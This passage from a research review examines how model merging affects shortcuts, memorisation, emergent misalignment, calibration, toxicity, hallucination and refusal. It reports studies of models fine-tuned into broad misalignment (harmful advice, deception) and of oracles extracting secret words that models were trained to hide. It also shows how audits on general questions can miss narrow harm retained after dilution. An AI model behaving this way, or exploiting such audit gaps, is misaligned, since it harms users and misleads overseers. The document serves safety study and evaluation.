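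The average of six such copies lost nearly all the shortcuts, with accuracy on them close to chance. It did slightly better than the individual copies on ordinary reviews. A single model trained on all the copies' data kept most of the shortcuts. Zaman and colleagues also trained two copies that shared one shortcut and each had one of their own. After averaging, the shared shortcut survived with a small loss and the other two faded, so averaging does not always erase shortcuts.

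One pair of parent models shows how a test can miss a loss. Both parents passed the test for one rule, but one did so with a broader rule that gave the same answers. Partway between the two parents, the merged model switched from one rule to the other and almost never used both. Scores on a test that either rule could pass would barely change at the switch.

To explain why shared knowledge survives, Zaman and colleagues estimated which weights each behaviour depends on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the important weights in two pairs of models was 0.81 and 0.77 for classifying reviews, and 0.69 and 0.68 for the shortcuts. They conclude that distinct sets of weights handle unshared knowledge. The lower overlap for the shortcuts is consistent with this, but an overlap of nearly 0.7 is weak evidence for separate sets.

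Zaman and colleagues then tried averaging as a way to remove social bias. One parent learned to classify tweets from data whose labels correlated with the author's age, and the other from data whose labels correlated with the author's gender. Averaging reduced the difference in how the model treated age groups from 0.185 to 0.063, and the difference for gender from 0.122 to 0.047. Accuracy fell by about half a point. They chose a separate mixing weight for each bias, so the two results come from different merges. Joint training also reduced both biases and was more accurate.

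The third experiment measured memorisation. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on news articles, using some articles to train every copy and each of the others to train only one. They scored memorisation by comparing how well the original GPT-2 and the fine-tuned model predicted an article. The original scores 1, and lower scores mean stronger memorisation.

| Parents in the average | Articles that one parent saw | Articles that all parents saw |
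|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Memory of the shared articles hardly changed, while memory of the unshared ones weakened with every parent added. Zaman and colleagues present this as a way to protect private data, but the merged models had not fully forgotten the unshared articles. The scores behave like ratios of perplexity, so the average of three parents would score about 1.3 on entirely new articles, and an article that scores 0.66 still stands out from new ones. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that a standard test for detecting training data could not effectively distinguish the merged models' memorisation from their parents'.

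### Coloured patches on photographs

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, repeated the idea with images. They trained a small network to 61.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They then trained two copies of it on the same photographs with a small patch added to half of them. For one copy, the patch was in the top left corner and its colour indicated the class, while for the other it was in the bottom right corner and a pattern of black and white pixels indicated the class.

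Hess and colleagues averaged these two copies, and also two copies that had both learned the colour patch. The table gives accuracy in per cent when every test image has the patch:

| Mixing weight of the parent that learned the patch | Colour, known to one parent | Pattern, known to one parent | Colour, known to both parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| 0.9 | 96.3 | 92.8 | 98.3 |
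| 0.7 | 79.0 | 65.5 | 97.2 |
| 0.3 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 97.2 |

In the last column, both parents know the patch and the mixing weight is that of the first.

In an equal mix, accuracy with the colour patch was 65.0% if one parent had learned it and 96.7% if both had. The 65.0% is 66% of the specialist's score, but the merged model scored 60.9% without any patch, so only about 11% of the patch's benefit remained, even though the parent that had learned it supplied half the mix. Accuracy on ordinary photographs, which both parents could recognise, stayed at about 61% throughout.

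The benefits of the two patches also shrank at different rates. At a mixing weight of 0.7, the merged model kept about half the benefit of the colour patch but only a tenth of that of the pixel pattern. The mixing weight alone therefore does not determine how much of an unshared skill survives.

Hess and colleagues found that merging worked better when they trained one model on the two patches in turn and averaged its earlier and later states. An equal mix then scored 79.7% with the colour patch, compared with 65.0% for the separately trained parents. However, the later state had received twice as much training on patched images and retained a little of what it had learned about the colour patch, which may account for part of the advantage.

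### Single facts and the choice of partner

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts added by fine-tuning survive merging in a language model larger than BERT. They found questions that the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B answered incorrectly and, for each one, trained a LoRA adapter on Wikipedia text about the subject. This gave them 639 adapters that each corrected one answer. They merged each adapter repeatedly with randomly chosen others and counted how often the correction survived.

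Corrections survived more often when the base model had already come close to choosing the right answer. The size of the weight change predicted survival poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Rahamim and colleagues also took adapters that had survived every merge and combined them with groups of fragile or robust adapters. The survival of the selected adapters barely changed. They conclude that survival depends mainly on the adapter and not on its partners.

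*Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) challenges the idea that mergeability is an intrinsic property, and examines how it changes with the partner and the merging method. Rahamim and colleagues' test is also limited because they deliberately used partners with no shared knowledge. It can show that partners lacking a fact have similar effects on the merge, but not what happens when the partner also contains that fact. Choosing adapters with a perfect record also made any effect of the partner hard to detect.

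### Emergent misalignment

The parent models were trained on all of the planted behaviours. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, is a side effect of fine-tuning on something else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and many other kinds of data.

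In the usual test for emergent misalignment, a model answers a few open-ended questions, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues point out that the rate of misaligned answers depends on the judge, the thresholds and the questions, and can reflect a general loss of ability instead of misalignment. They define emergent misalignment more strictly, as an increase in misalignment outside the training domain that is caused by fine-tuning and not explained by a loss of ability.

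The effect is also less universal than the early experiments suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Fine-tuning on medical data can make smaller models misaligned, though. The merging experiments also used existing models that other researchers had already shown to be misaligned.

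### Merging two misaligned models

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) reports the most direct test of emergent capabilities under merging. It uses public LoRA adapters for two instruction-tuned base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model has one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. All four adapters cause broad misalignment, meaning misaligned answers to general questions, as well as the narrow harm they were trained for.

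Zhou and Rodolà averaged the medical and financial adapters for each base model. They measured retention relative to a straight line between the two parents' rates of broad misalignment, so 100% means that the merge inherited the behaviour in proportion to the mixing weights. For comparison, they also merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task:

| Base model | Partner | Partner's weight 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
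|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | misaligned | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | benign | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | misaligned | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | benign | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

Merges of two misaligned parents kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment across the full range of mixing weights. An equal mix of a misaligned parent and a benign one kept almost none. This matches the results with planted shortcuts and patches, although the misaligned parents had trained on different subjects and neither was trained to be broadly misaligned.

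Other work suggests what the two parents might share. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separately trained misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. It ranks their attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their contribution to misaligned answers. Three of the top five positions were the same in all three models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of directions in a model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. If different harmful datasets strengthen the same existing pattern, averaging the adapters should preserve it. Neither experiment merged models, and the second result could also reflect a general improvement in alignment.

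Models with similar overall misalignment rates can also differ greatly in how they misbehave. Domingues and colleagues found this when they tested fine-tuned models for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. A merge with 95% retention might therefore be misaligned in a somewhat different way from its parents.

### Secret words that merged models could not extract

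Zhou and Rodolà also looked for an ability that joint training produces but neither parent has much of. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). The user runs the model under study on a text and records its activations. These replace some of the words in the oracle's prompt, which also includes a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive opinion.

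Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to play a guessing game, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle has to find the word from the model's activations, a task it never trained on. An oracle can sometimes answer a question by reconstructing the text the model was reading, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a problem that makes oracles hard to evaluate. Reconstructing the prompt does not help much here, since the secret word isn't in it.

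Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracles, one trained to classify text from activations and the other to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions. They compared the merges with an oracle trained on both tasks. On Qwen3-8B, the results for extracting secret words were:

| Oracle | Correct words |
|---|---|
| Either parent | at most 9.5% |
| Merges of the two parents | 6.2–12.6% |
| Joint training on both tasks | 23.7% |

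An equal linear average did better than the other merges, which included TIES and various weighted combinations. It reached 53% of the jointly trained oracle's success with secret words, but 84% of the oracle's above-chance classification ability.

The jointly trained oracle's ability is more likely to come from the combination of tasks than from the extra examples. In Karvonen and colleagues' training set, classification supplied 336,000 of the roughly 400,000 examples in these two tasks. If the classification parent used the same examples, it had already been trained on most of the data.

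Zhou and Rodolà attribute the failure to the limited set of weights that merging can reach. The best-fitting weighted sum of the parents' updates accounted for only 37% of the jointly trained update's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Allowing separate coefficients for each part of the network raised these figures to 40% and 33%. The parents' updates were almost at right angles to each other, so they were not cancelling out.

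They then started from the closest weighted sum and gradually added back the missing part of the jointly trained update. The success rate for extracting secret words rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. The missing part extracted no words on its own, so it works only together with what the parents learned.

This limit applies to the jointly trained weights and may not apply to the ability. The stronger evidence is that none of the merges tested did much better than the parents. However, two of the merges used coefficients chosen to match the joint oracle's weights rather than to extract secret words. A search that scored secret-word extraction directly would be a stricter test of the claim.

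### A worked case: broad misalignment fades before narrow harm

When only one parent is misaligned, the broad misalignment usually fades faster than the narrow harm. Zhou and Rodolà merged each misaligned adapter with a benign one, which had mixing weight λ. They first scaled the benign update to match the size of the misaligned one in each part of the network.

With λ set to 0.4, the merge for the Qwen adapter trained on bad medical advice contains 60% of the misaligned update and 40% of the benign one. If behaviour followed the mixing weights, the merged model would keep 60% of both its broad misalignment and its harmful medical advice. It kept 10% of the misalignment and 37% of the harmful advice.

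To see what this means for testing, suppose that the original model gave misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. These starting rates are invented, but the retention figures are real:

| | Original model | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to general questions | 30% | 3% |
| Misaligned answers to medical questions | 60% | 22% |

An auditor who asked the merged model 50 general questions would get one or two misaligned answers on average, and about one time in five would get none. Fifty medical questions would produce about 11. An auditor who asked only general questions could easily conclude that the merge had removed the problem, while patients who asked the model for advice would still get harmful answers.

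The merge made the model safer in both respects. The audit is misleading because broad misalignment is a good warning sign in the original model but a poor one after dilution. Testing the merged model on each parent's training subject would help, but people who merge downloaded adapters may not know what those subjects were. Testing the adapters separately before merging is not enough, since the same adapter loses nearly all its broad misalignment when merged with one adapter and keeps it when merged with another.

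Zhou and Rodolà found the same order in most of their tests. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, narrow harm had significantly higher retention than broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly lower retention in none. In most of the other six, dilution was either very slight or so heavy that both behaviours had nearly disappeared. The pattern also held when the Llama adapters were merged with two other partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval.

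The size of the gap varies a good deal. Diluting the medical Qwen adapter with random weight changes at λ = 0.25 left it with 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow harm. Under the same dilution, the financial Qwen adapter kept 87% of its broad misalignment and 88% of its narrow harm.

Matching the sizes of the updates also makes the gap easier to see than it might be in practice. Without matching, a merge with the mathematics adapter still showed the gap at all five mixing weights tested, but the retrieval adapter removed both kinds of misalignment when it made up only 10% of the mix. With an adapter this strong, a clean result on general questions would not have been misleading.

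### How secure the measurements are

All these rates depend on a language model's judgement of the answers. Zhou and Rodolà had a model from another developer score 621 of the same answers, and one person score 62. Agreement with the main judge, corrected for chance, was 0.79 for the second model and 0.80 for the person, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they changed the thresholds for alignment and coherence, between 19 and 22 of the 28 comparisons remained significant, and none reversed.

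The small number of questions is a greater weakness. Each comparison in the main experiment uses about 1,400 coherent answers, but the general and medical question sets contain only eight questions each, while Domingues and colleagues' benchmark has 3,202 test items. More answers to the same questions cannot show whether other questions would give the same gap. Schreiber and Goldstein note that in the original study, the eight general questions gave a misalignment rate of 20%, whereas 48 questions that its researchers had fixed in advance gave 6%.

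Zhou and Rodolà made the medical and general questions as similar as possible. For example, they changed a question about earning money quickly so that it came from a doctor. This is a sensible way to isolate the subject, but no matching financial set existed, so they wrote one. They advise readers concerned about this difference between the medical and financial sets to treat the medical adapters as the main evidence, which leaves one adapter on each base model.

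The fine-tuning data may also affect how easily misalignment disappears. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved training examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained much of the effect. Merging with a benign model might also change the style of the answers as well as their content. Diluting with random weight changes helps rule out an effect of style, because a random update contains no learned style.

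Zhou and Rodolà merge only LoRA adapters in all their experiments. Merging fully fine-tuned models also mixes parts that these adapters don't touch, such as word embeddings. The experiments with BERT, GPT-2 and the image network did merge whole models, and they support the distinction between shared and unshared knowledge, but they don't test whether broad misalignment fades before narrow harm.

### TIES removes more than linear averaging

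The merging rule affects how quickly both behaviours fade. Zhou and Rodolà repeated the dilution with several rules, using fewer answers for each measurement. The table gives retention of broad misalignment, then of narrow harm, for the medical merge on Qwen:

| Benign partner's weight | Linear | DARE | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% / 85% | 86% / 85% | 48% / 66% |
| 0.2 | 55% / 70% | 56% / 76% | 26% / 50% |
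| 0.3 | 34% / 50% | 30% / 55% | 8% / 30% |
| 0.4 | 5% / 28% | 7% / 33% | 1% / 9% |

At a weight of 0.4, the linear merge kept 5% of one behaviour and 28% of the other, compared with 10% and 37% in the main experiment. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the same behaviour survived better in both cases.

TIES removed more of both behaviours than linear averaging did at every weight, on both Llama and Qwen. Zhou and Rodolà describe it as somewhat more selective against broad misalignment, but much of the difference disappears when merges with similar narrow harm are compared. TIES at 0.3 kept 8% of the broad misalignment and 30% of the narrow harm, while linear averaging at 0.4 kept 5% and 28%. TIES seems mostly to dilute both behaviours more strongly than linear averaging does at the same weight.

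Rahamim and colleagues saw a related pattern with planted facts. More of their corrections survived reliably under simple averaging than under TIES, and more under TIES than under KnOTS, a method for merging adapters. This is compatible with the MergeBench results, in which TIES preserved slightly more of the base model's general knowledge than the other rules did.

### Pruning tests and why broad misalignment is fragile

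Zhou and Rodolà considered whether broad misalignment fades first because it depends on many small weight changes. They tested this without a merge partner, by deleting parts of the misaligned adapters' own updates. They kept either the largest changes or the same number chosen at random. These are the results for the medical adapters, again with broad misalignment first and narrow harm second:

| Changes kept | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
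|---|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 88% / 94% | 87% / 99% |
| Largest 25% | 74% / 86% | 57% / 80% |
| Random 75% | 48% / 67% | 36% / 59% |
| Random 50% | 1% / 7% | 1% / 6% |
| Random 25% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |

The largest quarter of the changes preserved most of both behaviours, which counts against the idea that broad misalignment depends on small changes. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an update's direction matters more than its size. They also argue that the adapter stores narrow harm more redundantly than broad misalignment, because narrow harm outlasted broad misalignment in all 30 tests with random subsets.

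The tests do not clearly separate the effect of the update's direction from that of its size. Keeping a random half of the changes also halves the update's average effect on each layer, unless the remaining changes are scaled up to compensate. The results suggest that they were not scaled up. Keeping a random 60% of the changes preserved about 30% of the narrow harm on Qwen and no more than about 10% of the broad misalignment, close to the result of scaling the whole update to 60% strength. DARE, which does scale up the remaining changes, did about as well as linear averaging. The loss may therefore come mainly from weakening the update.

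A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning establishes narrow harm more firmly, so the update must be weakened more before the model returns to a harmless answer. Rahamim and colleagues' results fit this, because the facts that survived merging best were also those that training had made most probable relative to the alternatives. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar pattern during training. The models that became misaligned on insecure code had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared. The narrow and broad effects separated less reliably on medical data, where early stopping avoided the broad one in 67% of cases. Weakening a finished update may partly reverse the order of learning, removing the broad behaviour while much of the narrow one remains.

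## Measurements of calibration, hallucination and internal knowledge

Accuracy tests can miss changes in how confident a model is, how often it invents details, and what information it holds but doesn't use. Researchers have measured all three in merged models and found both beneficial and harmful side effects, sometimes from the same merge.

### How a model can keep its accuracy and lose its calibration

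Calibration, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) defines it, compares a model's confidence with its chance of being right, so about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into groups of similar confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size n:

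ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones before and after fine-tuning:

| | Easy: correct | Easy: confidence | Hard: correct | Hard: confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 of 50 | 80% | 20 of 50 | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| After | 40 of 50 | 95% | 20 of 50 | 85% | 60% | 0.30 |

Accuracy has not changed, but confidence is now 15 points too high on the easy questions and 45 points too high on the hard ones. Someone who checked only the low-confidence answers would now miss most of the mistakes.

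ECE is useful only alongside accuracy, because a model that guesses among four options with 25% confidence each time has an ECE of about zero.

### Calibration between a base model and its instruction-tuned version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured how much instruction tuning worsened calibration and tried to reverse the effect by merging. They merged pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their official instruction-tuned versions. In the seven Gemma and Qwen models, instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro from between 0.02 and 0.07 to between 0.33 and 0.66, because it made the models overconfident. On the science test GPQA, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy.

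These are the results for SLERP merges of Gemma-3-12B, with IFEval as the test of instruction following:

| Weight of instruction-tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | Hard maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
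| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

The halfway merge removed 53% of the added calibration error and was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent. Hu and colleagues emphasise such "sweet spots" and suggest 0.5 as a default weight. But the halfway merge also lost 30 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the main purpose of instruction tuning. They acknowledge and plot this trade-off. A weight of 0.9 is safer for this model because it lost less than a point on IFEval and on maths, but it removed only a fifth of the added calibration error.

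The same weight had very different effects on other models:

| Merge with weight 0.9 | ECE: base | ECE: instruction-tuned | ECE: merged | IFEval: instruction-tuned | IFEval: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.024 | 0.533 | 0.430 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.063 | 0.451 | 0.277 | 71.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.059 | 0.191 | 0.064 | 73.0 | 39.2 |

All three merges were at least as accurate on MMLU-Pro as the instruction-tuned model. A developer who measured only accuracy and calibration would have rated the Llama merge best, although it had lost nearly half its IFEval score.

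Some of the IFEval losses may come from problems with prompt formats or unfinished answers rather than lost skill. Linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.1 on IFEval at a weight of 0.5, 32.7 at 0.6 and 56.9 at 0.9, while the SLERP merge at 0.6 scored 53.4. The linear and SLERP merges at 0.6 had almost identical accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, so lost skill seems a less likely explanation for the 21-point gap between them on IFEval.

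Hu and colleagues also conclude that merging helps larger models more. On MMLU-Pro, the best merges of the 12B and 27B Gemma models beat their instruction-tuned parents by over four points, and those of smaller Gemma models by much less. The Qwen gains did not rise steadily with size, since the best SLERP merges gained 1.3 points at 1.5B, 5.1 at 3B and 2.8 at 7B. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly inconsistent effect of size for instruction tuning itself. Tuning reduced the variety of a model's predictions and made them less accurate as probabilities, and these effects were larger in larger models, but not reliably across model families.

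A simpler remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw output scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot raise accuracy or improve open-ended text. These objections are fair, but Hu and colleagues don't support them with a measured comparison. Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer who needs only reliable confidence scores could use it without risking the model's other abilities.

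### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge across the same range

Mixing in a pretrained model also dilutes safety training. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues tested the SLERP range on ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer, and on WMDP, where a higher score means more hazardous knowledge:

| Weight of instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B: WMDP |
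|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The ToxiGen scores fell towards the base models' level, and most of the fall came with only 10% of the base mixed in. At that ratio, Gemma lost 28 points, about two-thirds of the gap between its parent models' scores, and Qwen lost 25 points, more than the whole gap between its own parents. The same Gemma merge kept almost all of its IFEval score.

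It is unclear what those ToxiGen scores measure. *ToxiGen* (2022) describes a dataset of over 274,000 machine-written toxic and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups. *Eureka* (2024), a report on evaluating large models, describes two ways to use it, either asking a model to judge labelled sentences or having it continue a series of statements. Hu and colleagues call their test "generative toxicity", but they ran their evaluations with a standard software package whose *ToxiGen* task asks the model to classify text as hateful or not. If they used that task, the scores show how well the merges recognise hateful text, not how often they write it.

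Some models also appear to have given the same answer every time. Gemma's base and its first three merges all scored exactly 43.2. If that is the score for always choosing one of the two labels, always choosing the other would give 56.8, close to the 58 that the later Gemma merges and most of the Qwen merges scored. The fall from 86 to 58 would then mean that the merged model barely distinguished the two kinds of sentence. That is still a serious loss, but it is weak evidence about the text the model would produce.

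WMDP scores changed much less, though 15 of the 18 merges scored higher than both parents, probably because merging improved knowledge in general. Qwen's WMDP score and MMLU-Pro accuracy both peaked at a weight of 0.7.

### Does the public base model set a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that these merges create no new risk for the community, because anyone who wants a model without safety training can already download the pretrained base. They call the base the "Safety Floor" and claim that merging it with its instruction-tuned version always produces a model at least as safe.

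The paper's own results do not support the second claim. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and most scored above it on WMDP. These differences are small, and the doubts about the ToxiGen scores apply here too, so they are weak evidence that the merges are more dangerous. They do show that a merge can score outside the range of its parents. The paper's main result shows the same for accuracy, and there is no reason to expect only desirable properties to exceed both parents.

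A larger problem is that a model's danger depends on what it can do for a user as well as on the knowledge it contains. Gemma's pretrained base scored 19.4 on IFEval, so it is an awkward assistant even for harmful tasks. The merge with a weight of 0.9 scored 76.2 and may have lost much of its safety training. A model that follows instructions well and has few safeguards could be more useful to an attacker than the pretrained base, even if both contain the same knowledge.

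The argument is stronger for determined attackers, who can already fine-tune the public base to follow instructions or edit an instruction-tuned model to stop it refusing, so an extra merge gives them little. But most people who use a merge would otherwise have used the instruction-tuned model, so that model is the right reference for them. Compared with it, the merge did worse on both ToxiGen and WMDP. Hu and colleagues do advise thorough safety testing before deploying such a merge.

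### Hallucination in merged image-and-text models

Merged models can also make some errors more often than their parent models did. Li, Fang and colleagues (*MergeHEIR*, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. From each starting model, they trained four specialists in charts, geometry, reading text in images and general visual questions. They then merged the four with eight methods, including task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock and Iso-C.

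Their main measure was the hallucination rate on AMBER, the percentage of image descriptions that mention something the image does not contain. They compared merges with specialists on two models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, and all 16 merges had a higher rate than the specialists' average. They tested a correction on these two and on InternVL3.5-8B. These are means over the eight merging methods, in per cent:

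| Model | Hallucination: specialists | Hallucination: merged | Hallucination: corrected | Specialist skills: merged | Specialist skills: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.5 | 54.4 | 22.2 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.8 | 25.4 | 21.1 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | – | 67.4 | 62.8 | 55.1 | 54.8 |

Tests of the targeted skills would not have revealed how much the eight 3B merges differed in hallucination. Their average scores on the specialist benchmarks were all between 60.6 and 61.1, while their hallucination rates ranged from 41.0% to 59.6%.

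Li and colleagues attribute the increase to interference with how the model uses visual evidence. The specialists share a frozen image encoder, so merging doesn't change the form in which an image reaches the language layers. But each specialist's language layers have adapted to use that input differently. Merging disrupts how the layers work together, and the model then relies more on what usually appears in such scenes, so it might mention a fork because the picture shows a plate.

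Because the encoder was frozen, the cause must lie in the language layers, but the rest of the explanation is untested. It also has to account for the merges' good results on other visual tasks. For example, the 3B merges still scored over 92% on questions about scanned documents, which would be hard to do if they had stopped using the image. Swapping or masking the image and measuring how much the description changes would test the explanation more directly.

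Another possibility is that the merges write longer descriptions, which have more chances to include an error. Specialists trained to answer questions may have learned to be brief, and averaging them could bring back the starting model's longer style. Li and colleagues compare the merges with the specialists, not the starting model, so they cannot rule this out.

### What the correction recovers

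The correction is a second round of training. Li and colleagues gave the merged model 10,000 pairs of answers, one accurate and one hallucinated, and trained it to prefer the accurate one. To protect the specialist skills, they limited which weight changes the training could make. For a layer whose inputs on the specialists' tasks form the columns of a matrix H, a weight change ΔW leaves the layer's outputs on those tasks unchanged if:

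ΔW · H = 0

They recorded H on 500 examples from each task and looked for input directions that these examples hardly use. Every five training steps, they removed any accumulated change that acted on other directions. Training without this restriction reduced hallucination about as much but lowered the average specialist score by a further 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.3 on InternVL3.5-8B.

The correction reduced the hallucination rate in all 24 combinations of model and merging method. On the 7B model, it removed nearly all of the increase from merging. On the 3B model, the final rate was well below that of the original specialists, so the training did more than undo the effect of merging. Giving the unmerged specialists the same training would show how much of the gain depends on merging.

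A second measure suggests a smaller benefit. When a language model checked the 3B merges' descriptions sentence by sentence, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 28.8% to 26.0%, about a tenth, whereas the rate per description fell by more than half. The sentence-level test used different images and counted finer errors, but shorter descriptions could also explain the gap.

The protection covers only skills that the 500 examples exercise. The procedure also requires gradient training, and one of the main conveniences of merging is that it normally avoids such training.

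### Benchmark scores and internal probes

Unlike benchmarks, which measure a model's behaviour, probes measure what information its internal activations contain. To build a probe, a researcher runs sentences through the model, records its activations and trains a simple classifier on them to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

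Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, tested both the behaviour and the internal knowledge of the same merged models. They merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with its coding version and, separately, with its mathematics version, using linear averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES. They measured behaviour with five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and internal knowledge with more than 160 probing tasks on the last layer, covering word structure (morphology), sentence structure (syntax), meaning, reasoning and discourse.

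On the benchmarks, the merges mostly scored between their parents, and those made with TIES often scored below both. But probing showed that nearly all the merges with the mathematics model contained more accessible information about morphology and syntax than either parent did. The gain was smaller for merges with the coding model.

Sigrist and Waldis conclude that the two kinds of test diverge. Correlations between them were strongest for morphology and syntax, but even there they were weak, ranging from 0.14 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.33 means that one score accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. SLERP and linear averaging still generally did better than TIES and DARE on both kinds of test, though by less on the probes. The evidence therefore suggests that the tests differ more in how far apart they place the methods, and in how the merges compare with their parents, than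 in which methods come out best.

The weak correlation is also less surprising because the tests cover different subjects. A model that encodes plurals more clearly has no obvious advantage on graduate-level physics. Probing for the facts that the benchmark questions require would better test whether merged models hold knowledge they fail to use. The bioacoustic model described earlier is a clearer example of such unused knowledge, since it could give either name of a species but rarely both together.

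SLERP's advantage may not generalise either, since SLERP did worse than linear averaging in Harmon and colleagues' less certain results for a Qwen2.5 coding model. Each result covers only one model family, and Sigrist and Waldis tested only English.

### Why side effects can go either way

Whether a merge improves or harms a property as a side effect depends partly on which parent model has that property. Hu and colleagues' pretrained models were well calibrated but poor at following instructions, so mixing them in improved calibration and damaged instruction following. The arithmetic applies equally to habits the developer wants to keep and those the developer wants to remove.

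Averaging models may not correct a fault they all share. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of CLIP image classifiers fine-tuned with the same settings but different random seeds. Accuracy improved but calibration did not. Combining the models' predictions instead (ensembling) improved both. An ensemble becomes less confident when its members disagree, whereas a merged model makes only one prediction. The parent models had also learned the same task from the same data, so they probably shared any overconfidence, and averaging usually preserves shared behaviours.

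The hallucination in Li and colleagues' merges could have either kind of cause. If the starting model hallucinated more than the specialists fine-tuned from it, averaging may simply have weakened an improvement from fine-tuning. If it hallucinated less than the merges, merging must have created the problem. Measuring the starting model's hallucination rate would help separate these explanations. Giving the specialists more weight in the merge might help in the first case but could worsen the interference in the second.

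With a single mixing weight, a developer must accept all of these changes together. Restoring only part of the network may make it possible to get some of them without the others. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, reset a chosen range of layers in instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to their pretrained weights. The models' answers became much more varied while their quality stayed high, and some choices of layers balanced the two much better than others. A developer who used this method to restore calibration would still have to check whether the same layers support the model's refusals.

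## Safety tests: refusal and harm recognition after merging

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. In the published tests, merged models usually kept refusing these requests when all their parent models descended from the same safety-trained model, but usually refused less when only one parent refused them.

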